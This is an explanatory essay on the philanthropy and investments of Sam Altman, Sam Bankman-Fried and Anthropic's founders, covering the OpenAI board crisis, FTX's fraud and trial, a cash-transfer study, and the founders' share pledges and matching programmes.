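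Investors objected to OpenAI's structure as much as to the ideas. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, wanted to bring Altman back, appoint a new board of founders and investors with "skin in the game", and replace the non-profit with an ordinary company. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. Altman returned on 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, but D'Angelo kept his, which is hard to explain if the crisis was a fight to rid OpenAI of effective altruists.

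Most later accounts describe a dispute about trust. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part, and that the directors were mainly concerned that Altman was centralising power and escaping their oversight. Altman denied trying to manipulate the board but admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in his conflicts with it. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI's new board. In March 2024 the board announced that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

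In a podcast interview that May, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting from insiders, also describes accusations and shifting alliances inside the company. In October 2025, Sutskever testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit about a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

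Sutskever had worked closely with Altman for years and had become one of his main critics. OpenAI's new board had good reason to want the affair to end quietly. But Toner, Sutskever and WilmerHale all identified trust as the central issue, despite their different interests.

The effective altruist reading has some basis, however. Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and directors who feared AI would take that more seriously than most. Over the weekend of the dismissal, the board approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. It seems most likely that the directors' ideas affected how much Altman's lack of candour worried them, but that they would have had a serious grievance anyway.

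Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to effective altruist organisations, concluded that the world should not rely on voluntary governance of this kind. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that competition between companies explained the major events in AI, and that ideologies "don't really matter that much". OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, under a non-profit foundation.

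### Giving that looks like investing

Altman and his husband, the software engineer Oliver Mulherin, signed the Giving Pledge in May 2024. In their three-sentence *Pledge letter*, Altman and Mulherin (2024) thank the people who built the "scaffolding of society" and promise to build it higher. They intend to focus their giving on "supporting technology that helps create abundance for people".

The letter is dated 18 May, a day after Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. The couple had married in January, which is a more ordinary reason to make plans about money than bad publicity, and couples rarely decide overnight to give away half a fortune. A sceptic could still see the pledge as a response to the bad publicity.

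The choice of cause is more informative than the date. Effective altruists start from a problem, whereas Altman and Mulherin start from a means, technology, and a result, abundance, which are also what Altman looks for when he invests. Suppose he wants to put $100 million into fusion power. He could do it in three ways:

| Use of the $100 million | Who owns the result | Who gets any profit |
|---|---|---|
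| Altman buys shares in a fusion company | Altman and the other shareholders | Altman and the other shareholders |
| A foundation he has endowed buys the shares | The foundation and the other shareholders | The foundation, which must use its part for charity |
| The foundation pays a university to publish research on plasma | Anyone who can use the research | Companies that use it well |

All three would support technology that might create abundance. US law would allow the second to count as charitable spending if the foundation's main purpose was charitable and making money was not a significant purpose. So whether a contribution is a gift depends on whether the giver keeps a claim on the profits and whether the project would have found the money anyway, not on the field it goes to.

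By this test, fusion research is a poor candidate for donations when a company can sell the results, because Altman and other investors already pay for it. It is a better candidate when the results are useful to everyone but not profitable, such as measurements of basic physical properties. Donating to either kind of research would be consistent with the letter.

Altman described the economic view behind this most fully in a post on X on 4 July 2025. He wrote that he believed in "techno-capitalism", by which he meant encouraging people to make a lot of money and then finding ways to spread wealth widely, and that neither worked without the other. He would rather hear politicians explain how everyone could have what billionaires have than how to get rid of billionaires. He said he had believed this at 20 and 30 and still did at 40.

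The phrase sounds like Andreessen's "techno-capital machine", but Andreessen thinks the machine spreads the gains by itself, through low prices, while Altman thinks somebody has to distribute them. Altman's view is closer to ordinary American liberalism than to e/acc, and it leaves open who should distribute the gains.

### The cash experiment

In 2015, the year OpenAI began, Altman pledged $10 million to start the research lab that became OpenResearch, according to Observer. He expected AI to change the economy and wanted to know what regular cash payments would do for ordinary people. The lab's main project eventually cost $60 million. Altman helped raise the money and gave $14 million himself.

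The experiment followed 3,000 people on lower incomes in Texas and Illinois for three years. Researchers chose about a third of them at random to receive $1,000 a month with no conditions. The others received $50 a month and served as the comparison group. The payments came to about $40 million, which left about $20 million for the research.

OpenResearch released the first results in July 2024. Recipients of the $1,000 spent much of it on essentials and had more freedom to choose where to live and what work to take. The researchers concluded that cash "gives people increased agency to decide how to prioritize their needs" but does not alone cure a chronic illness or make housing affordable. Economists who analysed the effects on work found that recipients were about 2 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group, worked a little over an hour less a week and, excluding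 the payments, had incomes about $1,500 a year lower. Recipients' stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these gains faded by the second.

For each $1,000 of extra cash, recipients earned about $130 less than they otherwise would have. Supporters and opponents of basic income can reasonably disagree about how much that loss matters. The experiment can't settle the question that interested Altman, because most recipients could still find work. Nobody knows how people would use $1,000 a month if AI had made their skills worthless, or what would happen to rents if everyone in a town received it.

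The study is good evidence that Altman gave some of his money because of an idea. He received no shares in return, and he first committed to it when few people were talking about AI taking jobs. But the idea was not effective altruism. At GiveWell's average of $5,500 per life saved by malaria nets, $60 million could have saved nearly 11,000 lives. An effective altruist could defend the experiment only as research that might improve how governments spend far larger sums. E/acc supporters had no particular reason to want it either.

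In April 2026 Altman told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as strongly as he once had, because fixed payments might not be enough as AI changes the labour market. He has suggested "universal basic compute" instead, in which everyone would get a share of the computing capacity of a future OpenAI model that they could use, sell or donate to cancer research.

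Altman had described giving people a share of compute instead of cash on *All-In* in May 2024, two months before the study's results came out, so the results probably did not prompt the idea. The change also suits OpenAI. People can spend $1,000 a month on anything, but a share of compute is worth only what buyers will pay for it, so its owners lose money if the price falls. An income paid in compute would also make people depend on the companies that supply it.

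### What he owns

Altman's billions come largely from hundreds of startup investments. His holdings include Reddit, the payments company Stripe and the fusion company Helion. He put $375 million into Helion in 2021 and later $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which is trying to add ten healthy years to human life. He told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that these two investments had taken all of his liquid wealth.

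Altman's two stakes together were about 40 times what he gave to the cash experiment. Both companies could do enormous good, and Bostrom's argument that longer lives would let humanity wait for safer AI gives even a cautious person a reason to back Retro. But both could also make Altman much richer, so the investments alone don't show how much he cares about the good the companies might do.

Fortune (2025) reported that Altman earned $76,001 a year at OpenAI and owned no shares in it, though he had once held a tiny indirect stake through a fund associated with Y Combinator. In September 2024, when the press reported that a restructuring might give him a large share of the company, he told employees there were no plans for a "giant equity" stake, according to *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He still had no shares in early 2026. By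 then OpenAI was paying its staff of about 4,000 an average of $1.5 million each in shares, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026).

Altman now regrets not taking shares in OpenAI. At the New York Times DealBook Summit, where he appeared with Greg Brockman, who had urged him to take them, he said, "I should have listened to Greg." NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* puts Brockman's stake at nearly $30 billion and reports that Altman had told Vanity Fair that going without shares was a "big trust-destroying thing". That is plausible, because people who can't see why someone works so hard for $76,000 tend to suspect a motive worse than greed.

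Altman made a real sacrifice by not taking a stake, even though he had other money and may not have expected the stake to grow so large. If he had taken one like Brockman's and kept his pledge, he would owe charities about $15 billion from that stake alone. The value went instead to the other shareholders, including the non-profit, whose shares were worth more because he took none.

Altman still has conflicts of interest even though he owns no OpenAI shares. If OpenAI agreed to buy electricity from Helion, for instance, he would gain as a Helion shareholder. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of deals between OpenAI and companies in Altman's portfolio.

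In September Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing, saying that going public would be "ill-advised" given "everything happening with safety", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026). After Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. He defined pacing as putting safety and alignment "ahead of capabilities" while still making progress, according to Raj's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public* (2026).

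Altman has no shares, so he loses less from a delay than Brockman or the staff do, and his reasons are a little more credible. But OpenAI was also trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $840 billion in March. The delay therefore postponed the demands of public shareholders without leaving the company short of money.

### Which reading fits

The selection reading fits Altman's record best. He backed startups for years before anyone used the term e/acc, and he made his large investment in Helion before Verdon announced the movement in 2022. His investments look much the same before and after his exchange with the Beff Jezos account. He says his economic views have not changed since he was 20, though people often remember their past views as closer to their current ones than they were.

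Neither movement seems to have caused much of Altman's spending, but some of their ideas may have influenced it. In 2015 he believed that AI might destroy humanity and that someone would build it regardless. Those beliefs probably made him more willing to start a non-profit lab, and his wish to beat Google would have done the same. The cash experiment is the clearest case of him spending money because of an idea, and the amount was small for him.

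The view that Altman used these philosophies as justification explains his language better than his spending. He spoke of existential risk to governments, of acceleration to Verdon and of abundance to the Giving Pledge, so each audience heard something it liked. Semafor similarly argued in 2023 that OpenAI's lip service to safety had given it public relations cover. That may be true, but Altman had published his fears about AI in 2015, when he had no AI company to protect.

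Altman's known giving is small so far compared with his pledge. If his fortune were only $2 billion, the pledge would commit him and Mulherin to at least $1 billion. The $14 million for the cash study, part of which he had promised nine years earlier, would be 1.4 per cent of that. He has not broken the pledge, since it sets no deadline before his death, and he is 41 and may have given privately. His promise of abundance will be hard to distinguish from his investing if the money eventually goes into companies like the ones he already owns, but not if he gives it to research that no investor would fund.

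## Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried followed effective altruism's advice about money more openly than any other founder. He took a trading job to give the income away, built a fortune that Forbes put at $24 billion, and promised nearly all of it to good causes. He also took billions of dollars from FTX's customers, which is why critics of effective altruism cite him so often.

### From MIT to Jane Street

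Bankman-Fried's parents, both law professors at Stanford, raised him as a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by how much they add to everyone's wellbeing. As a student at MIT he read Singer, became a vegan and campaigned against factory farming, so he already accepted most of EA's premises when he met MacAskill. *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (Fisher, 2022) describes a lunch near Harvard where MacAskill explained earning to give and suggested an internship at Jane Street, a New York trading firm. Bankman-Fried replied, "Yep. That makes sense." He interned there in the summer of 2013 and later returned full-time.

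Fisher wrote his profile for Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had invested $150 million in FTX. Sequoia removed the profile from its website two days before FTX filed for bankruptcy (Harper's, 2023). The profile is promotional, but it reports that Bankman-Fried gave away half his income early in his career, while he was at Jane Street, with the largest gifts going to the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. He was then an unknown trader with no public reputation to protect, so this is good evidence that effective altruism motivated his giving.

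In 2017 Bankman-Fried decided that his job at Jane Street was too safe. The firm had taught him to be risk-neutral when he traded, and he concluded that someone earning money to give to charity should treat their career the same way, because food helps a starving child equally whoever pays for it. He resigned without knowing what he would do next.

### Alameda and FTX

Late that year, bitcoin cost about 10 per cent more in Japan than in the United States, so a trader who bought $1 million of it in America and sold it in Japan could make roughly $100,000 before costs, if he could get the money through the banks. Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research to do this. A Japanese graduate student from the EA community opened the bank account, Jaan Tallinn supplied much of a $50 million loan, and the first 15 employees were all effective altruists. Alameda was to give half its profits to charities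 the movement approved of. Nishad Singh, one of the first recruits, told Fisher, "This thing couldn't have taken off without EA."

The price gap soon closed. In 2019 Bankman-Fried started FTX, an exchange where customers could trade cryptocurrencies and borrow to make bigger bets. He told 80,000 Hours (2022) that he had put the chance of any success at 20 per cent, and that nobody else at the company was as optimistic. But the biggest exchanges were making perhaps $2 billion a year, and a fifth of that is $400 million, so he thought FTX was worth trying even after discounting the figure heavily.

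By 2022, FTX's customers were trading $10–15 billion a day, according to *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the appeals court's opinion in his criminal case. Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda, which was FTX's largest customer and main market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can trade. In return, FTX let Alameda run up large debts on the exchange.

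### What the Future Fund promised and paid

In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in February 2022, Bankman-Fried said he had given away $50–100 million. He hoped to give billions a year within five to ten years, and thought there was a less than 10 per cent chance that he would give under $1 billion in total. He accepted that sceptics might call his gifts to date public relations, and suggested checking again in a year.

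Bankman-Fried gave mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in 2022 to pay for longtermist projects such as AI safety and preventing pandemics. It planned to spend at least $100 million that year and said it might spend up to $1 billion. By the autumn it had committed about $160 million, less than 1 per cent of Forbes's estimate of his fortune, and some of that never reached the grantees. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, and the fund's entire staff resigned, according to 80,000 Hours. Grantees who had received money had to ask whether it belonged to FTX's customers.

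Bankman-Fried's $500 million investment in Anthropic was more than three times what the Future Fund had committed. In his appeal, he put its eventual value at $1–1.4 billion, according to Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried’s bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the stake in two blocks in 2024, for about $884 million and $452 million, and used the money to repay creditors. The stake would have been worth far more had they kept it, but it would have been wrong to gamble on that with creditors' money.

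### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried applied the argument for risk-neutral giving to billions of dollars. He guessed that he could give away at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for it, since treating a single tropical disease can use up $1 billion a year and governments spend tens of trillions. He completely agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, who suggested that betting $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

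The economist Tyler Cowen pushed Bankman-Fried further in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Cowen described a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing. Bankman-Fried raised some caveats but defended playing on. When Cowen objected that he would end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

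Suppose a donor with $10 billion plays at the same odds and stakes everything each time. If he starts with $W$, then after $n$ rounds

$$\text{chance of having anything left} = 0.51^n \qquad \text{expected wealth} = 0.51^n \times 2^n W = 1.02^n W$$

| Rounds | Chance of having anything left | Fortune if he does | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | $20 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 5 | 3.5% | $320 billion | $11.0 billion |
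| 10 | 1 in 840 | $10.2 trillion | $12.2 billion |
| 20 | 1 in 706,000 | $10,500 trillion | $14.9 billion |

Each round raises his expected wealth by 2 per cent but almost halves his chance of having any money left. If he never stops, he is almost certain to lose everything, on average in about two rounds. The expected value keeps growing only because of a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. After 20 rounds, that fortune would be roughly twenty times all the household wealth in the world, so nobody could pay it out.

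Bankman-Fried's reasoning works much better for many smaller donors. If 1,000 people with $10 million each played one round independently, they would almost certainly finish with between $9.5 billion and $11 billion in total, and it would matter little to charities which of them had lost. But 80,000 Hours described him as the largest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. No comparable donors were making independent bets that could offset his losses.

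His argument also depends on the value of extra money falling very slowly as a cause receives more. A common alternative assumption is that each 1 per cent increase in a cause's funding does the same amount of good, so the value of a gift $G$ to a cause that already has $A$ is proportional to $\ln(1 + G/A)$. Under this assumption, a donor should stake $10 billion on Cowen's odds even once only if other donors are already providing at least about $240 billion. The causes Bankman-Fried cared about most had far less funding than that.

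Wiblin came to regret having called it "totally rational", in the episode's description, to prefer a 10 per cent chance of donating $15 billion to a certain $1 billion. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin (2022) said this was somewhere between an oversimplification and an error, and that he would lean towards the certain $1 billion. In a small field, $15 billion would multiply total funding two to five times, so the last grants would do much less good than the first. By the same formula, the gamble is better if other funding exceeds about $11.5 billion and worse if it doesn't, so reasonable people could disagree about that case. Wiblin added that a foundation that loses everything leaves people with half-finished projects and careers, so the result can be worse than never having given.

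In *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle*, Victor Haghani, who co-founded the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and his colleague James White thought Bankman-Fried's near-total lack of risk aversion might explain his story better than anything else (Haghani and White, 2022). They had never met anyone else who made important financial decisions this way. But someone with almost no aversion to risk can still gamble only with his own money.

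### What the trial established

Alameda's net assets fell from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion by June 2022, and its lenders wanted their money back. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' deposits and to send one lender a false balance sheet. FTX's co-founder Gary Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" into the exchange's code, which gave Alameda a $65 billion credit line. Customers' deposits also paid for investments, property and political donations, while Bankman-Fried assured the public that the deposits were safe. On 2 November 2022, a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them.

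In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in March 2024 and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. According to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026), Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, and said that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury. Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously* quotes Kaplan as saying that Bankman-Fried had made "a very bad bet about the probability of getting caught".

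In his defence, Bankman-Fried said he had believed that Alameda's assets exceeded its debts and that customers would get their money back. The appeals court rejected this argument in June 2026. Parker wrote that the fraud was complete as soon as the money went to Alameda, however strongly Bankman-Fried believed he could return it. Some customers had agreed to risky trading, but none had agreed to lend their deposits to his hedge fund.

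The bankruptcy process is on course to repay customers in full, and Bankman-Fried says this proves him right. But White attributes the repayments largely to a later rise in cryptocurrency prices and to the Anthropic stake. The payments are based on prices at the time of the bankruptcy, so a customer who had held one bitcoin had a claim for about $17,000, although a bitcoin was worth more than $100,000 two years later.

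Kaplan also denied Bankman-Fried a new trial in April 2026. In September, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, and the court was expected to decide by the end of the year whether to take it, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon that would take effect only after he completes his sentence. It would restore rights such as voting but would not release him early, according to White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*.

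### Ethics as reputation

A few days after the bankruptcy, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried in an exchange of messages whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He said that a lot of it had been, and described a "dumb game" in which people say the right things so that others will like them. He added that each decision had seemed fine by itself and that he hadn't seen how large their sum was until the end. Vox published the messages, which he said he had not meant to be public. He later said that he had been talking about the things companies do to look good, and that he did care about causes such as preventing pandemics.

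Bankman-Fried's admission hurt him, so it is stronger evidence than his earlier praise of giving. But it isn't clear which ethics he was disowning. Ellison told the jury that he considered himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fit that view. Someone who believed this could regard honesty as a matter of reputation and still sincerely want to do the most good. The messages don't settle whether his altruism was fake, though they suggest he had little respect for ordinary moral rules.

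### How the movement responded

80,000 Hours added a notice to its interview with Bankman-Fried saying that it no longer endorsed him as a positive example. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed both 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, roughly what it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Britain's charity regulator also opened an inquiry and concluded that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's funds.

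Effective Ventures has since turned its projects into independent organisations, so one failure is less likely to harm the others. MacAskill left its board. A small group of effective altruists also studied possible reforms to governance, whistleblowing and conflict-of-interest rules, but nobody had the authority to impose these on the whole movement.

The Mintz investigation left open whether EA leaders should have held Bankman-Fried up as a model. Time magazine reported in 2023 that former Alameda colleagues had warned EA leaders, including MacAskill, about him years before the collapse. About half of Alameda's staff had left in 2018 after a dispute over how he ran the firm. The warnings concerned his honesty and management, not the later theft of deposits, so leaders could have known about them without knowing of any crime, but they still had good reason not to present him as an example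 to follow.

### Did the ideas lead to the fraud?

The case for blaming EA starts with Ellison's testimony that working for Bankman-Fried had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal". If only the total amount of good counts, and a few thousand dollars can save a life, then taking deposits to rescue a fortune meant for charity can look justified. Ellison had once joked on her blog that people who avoid double-or-nothing bets were "lame and not EAs". She was hoping for a lighter sentence when she testified, but her account fits what Bankman-Fried had told Cowen.

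Effective altruists reply that their principles do not permit Bankman-Fried's theft, and MacAskill had warned against reasoning that the ends justify the means. The theft was also a terrible bet on utilitarian grounds, since it was likely to lose other people's savings and damage the reputation of every cause he supported. These arguments defend the philosophy well, but they are a weaker defence of the movement, which praised him for ambition and risk-taking and did little to check how he applied its ideas.

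Critics who think EA mainly gave Bankman-Fried cover have strong evidence for the early years. Without the movement, he would have struggled to find cheap loans and staff who trusted him. Later, his reputation for altruism appealed to journalists, and Sequoia evidently thought it would impress readers. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried swapped an expensive car for a Toyota because it was better for his image. Even so, customers probably cared more about FTX's low fees and celebrity advertisements than about his views on future generations.

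MacAskill, who discussed the collapse with the podcaster Sam Harris in *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, doubts that the fraud came from a careful calculation. He has pointed to research by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who interviewed dozens of white-collar criminals and found that few had weighed the pros and cons. That fits Bankman-Fried's claim that he drifted into the fraud, although he had a strong interest in saying so. Other crypto founders have committed fraud without EA's influence, including Alex Mashinsky of the lender Celsius and Do Kwon of Terraform, who both pleaded guilty.

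Bankman-Fried's choice of career fits the view that EA motivated him, and some of his publicity fits the view that he used it as a justification. EA probably made the fraud more likely by encouraging him to want an unlimited fortune and by surrounding him with people who trusted him, but greed and panic could have produced it anyway. Experiments on moral licensing can test whether good deeds make people feel entitled to bad ones.

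We can't infer from one case how often EA leads donors into fraud. Kaufman acted on the same argument for earning to give and broke no laws. We also can't know what Bankman-Fried would have done without the lunch near Harvard. To find out whether the ideas raise the risk of fraud, researchers would have to compare many founders who accepted them with similar founders who did not, but few people have become billionaires in order to give the money away.

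## Anthropic's founders and their pledges

FTX's bankruptcy managers sold Bankman-Fried's stake in Anthropic to repay his creditors. Anthropic's seven co-founders kept their shares, which were worth about $141 billion at its stock market launch price in November 2026. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of these shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, started the company in 2021 with Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. All seven had worked at OpenAI.

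### Ties to effective altruism

Dario Amodei joined Giving What We Can as a student in 2010. He was its 43rd member, according to the Turkish newspaper Takvim's *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı*. Members then promised a tenth of their income to fighting poverty in developing countries, and the organisation opened the pledge to other causes in 2014. A student gains no customers or political goodwill from such a promise, so it is good evidence that he cared about giving before he was rich.

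In an Associated Press article on KSL, Kaplan similarly recalls sharing a car with Amodei to an event for holders of an academic fellowship and spending the ride discussing which charities "could do the most good". Kaplan told this story in 2025, when it suited the company, but Amodei's early membership makes it believable.

Brown and Clark also took the 10 per cent pledge, as did Amanda Askell, who works on the ethics of Anthropic's AI model Claude, and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The Swedish business site Dagens PS, citing the Financial Times, reports that more than 60 current and former staff have pledged. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so even if all 60 still worked there, they would be about 1 per cent of the staff. Effective altruists were much more prominent among the people who started, financed and oversaw the company.

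Jaan Tallinn, who had lent money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz also invested. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, ran Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a body of five people with no financial interest in Anthropic who would eventually choose most of its board. The first trustees included Zach Robinson, who then ran the American arm of Effective Ventures, and Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell.

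### Keeping the label at a distance

Daniela Amodei told Wired in March 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it rather outdated. Her brother Dario has objected more strongly to being called a doomer, telling Big Technology (2025), "I get really angry when someone's like, 'This guy's a doomer.'"

Amodei explained his anger by talking about his father, who died of a rare illness in 2006. Within four years, a new treatment let doctors cure 95 per cent of cases of the illness, which had previously killed half its patients. After his father's death, Amodei switched from physics to biology, and he later moved to AI because he thought biology was too complicated for human researchers alone. Accelerationists make the same argument, that people die when technology is delayed. It also gives him a reason to build AI that doesn't depend on effective altruism.

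The denials are weak evidence about what the founders believe, because after FTX any company that needed customers had reason to avoid the effective altruism label. On the other hand, a person can give a tenth of his income to charity without accepting longtermism or taking part in the movement's other activities. The founders' use of their shares will be better evidence of their beliefs.

### What Anthropic and its founders have promised

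Anthropic went public at $83 a share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the amended prospectus lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each founder, or 1.7 billion in all. Eighty per cent of those shares were worth $113 billion at that price, close to the $112 billion in press reports. Under their pledge, each founder would give away about $16 billion and have about $4 billion left, slightly more than the $3.7 billion that Forbes estimated as each founder's entire fortune in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

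The table shows the value of the founders' promise and three other commitments at $83 a share. The share numbers come from Anthropic's filings, and the estimate of employees' pledges comes from the news site TechCrunch.

| Commitment | Approximate value | Who can still change it | When charities can benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | $113 billion | Each founder, since the pledge is not legally binding | Whenever the founder gives; no public deadline |
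| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Each employee, if he breaks the pledge before handing over the shares | For most staff, from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $46 billion | Anthropic has set the shares aside, but gives them only if the employee gives | At the same time as the employee's gift |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $71 billion | Anthropic, which owns the fund and decides on its grants | Whenever Anthropic chooses |

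The total is about $250 billion, or 18 per cent of the company, though Anthropic says roughly 20 per cent. These figures move with the share price, which has been about $95 but fell below $83 within a week of the launch.

Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that it is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and that stockholders had to approve it. It starts with 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares, nearly 850 million. It may fund grants to non-profits, help for workers who lose out to AI, or payments to particular groups of people, but Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

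The board may, but doesn't have to, add up to another 2 per cent of the company's shares to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by half. The next threshold is a share price of about $124.50, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. If the board added the full 2 per cent then, the fund would own 7 per cent of the company, worth about $148 billion.

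If Anthropic creates new shares for the fund, existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company. The founders own about a tenth, so they would pay for about a tenth of the fund, and staff and outside investors would pay for the rest. The fund should not surprise those investors, though. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market launches at the University of Florida, said that announcing it beforehand helps buyers "know what they're buying", according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*.

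### One employee's gift

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching programme, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026). Staff who joined by 2024 could apparently pledge up to half their shares and have Anthropic add three for every one they gave. Anthropic matches later recruits' pledges one for one, on up to a quarter of their shares. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 for one, so roughly two thirds of the pledged shares must be matched three for one.

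Manifold's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* imagines an employee called Alice who wants to give $100,000 to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. At three for one, she has to contribute only $25,000 of her own shares. At the launch price, the gift would go like this:

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Alice promises 300 shares, worth $24,900 | Alice, within limits that Anthropic set when it hired her |
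| Reserve | Anthropic sets aside 900 more shares | Anthropic, under the terms of the programme |
| Wait | Alice keeps her shares until she is allowed to give them, probably in spring 2027 | Nobody; the restrictions on sales and gifts set the date |
| Transfer | Both blocks of shares go into a donor-advised fund | Alice, who can't take them back afterwards |
| Sale | The 1,200 shares bring in $99,600 at $83, or $72,000 at $60 | The charity that runs the account |
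| Grant | The charity sends the money to MATS | The charity in law, Alice in practice |
| Use | MATS pays for training | MATS, within any conditions on the grant |

Alice could change her mind about MATS at any time before the grant, and a charity that learns of her pledge has no claim on the money. Manifold wrote its proposal while Anthropic was still private and Alice could not sell her shares on the stock market. It suggested that she swap them with an outside donor who had cash. MATS would get the money at once, and the other donor would keep any gain on the shares. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion then and more than twenty times as much when it went public, so MATS would have received money early but missed a large gain.

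If Alice sold her 300 shares and paid a third of the proceeds in tax, she would have $16,600 to spend. If she donates them instead, the match lets her direct nearly $100,000 to charity. Taking part is therefore weaker evidence of altruism than giving the same amount without a match, but she still loses $16,600 she could have kept.

Employees also gain votes by pledging shares to charity. Anthropic gives its staff a special class of share that has no monetary value but lets them vote on some important questions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the number of these votes is almost entirely proportional to how many shares an employee has pledged. He also concludes that employees and founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An employee who wants more influence over the company therefore has a non-charitable reason to pledge, although the people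 who give up the most money may also be those whose votes Anthropic should trust most.

### Amodei on the duty to give

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei explained why he thinks AI founders should give. He compared today's richest people with John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune at its height was about 2 per cent of the American economy. Elon Musk's fortune has already passed that share, and most of AI's effect on the economy is still to come. Amodei argues that democracy works partly because the economy needs ordinary people, which gives them bargaining power. If AI does most of the work, they lose that power, and a few very rich people could control what governments do.

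He concluded that the wealthy have an obligation to help prevent this, and he regretted that many people in the tech industry now see philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. He then mentioned the founders' 80 per cent pledge. The founders seem to have first disclosed it in December 2024, in a passing remark in a long video, which suggests that they did not design it for publicity.

Amodei didn't think gifts would be enough. He also supported progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular, and warned other billionaires that if they opposed a well-designed tax, they would eventually get a badly designed one. In June, Anthropic published policy proposals saying that if AI disrupted work on an unprecedented scale, governments might need to pay a basic income or share AI revenue through publicly owned funds and stakes in companies (Fortune, 2026).

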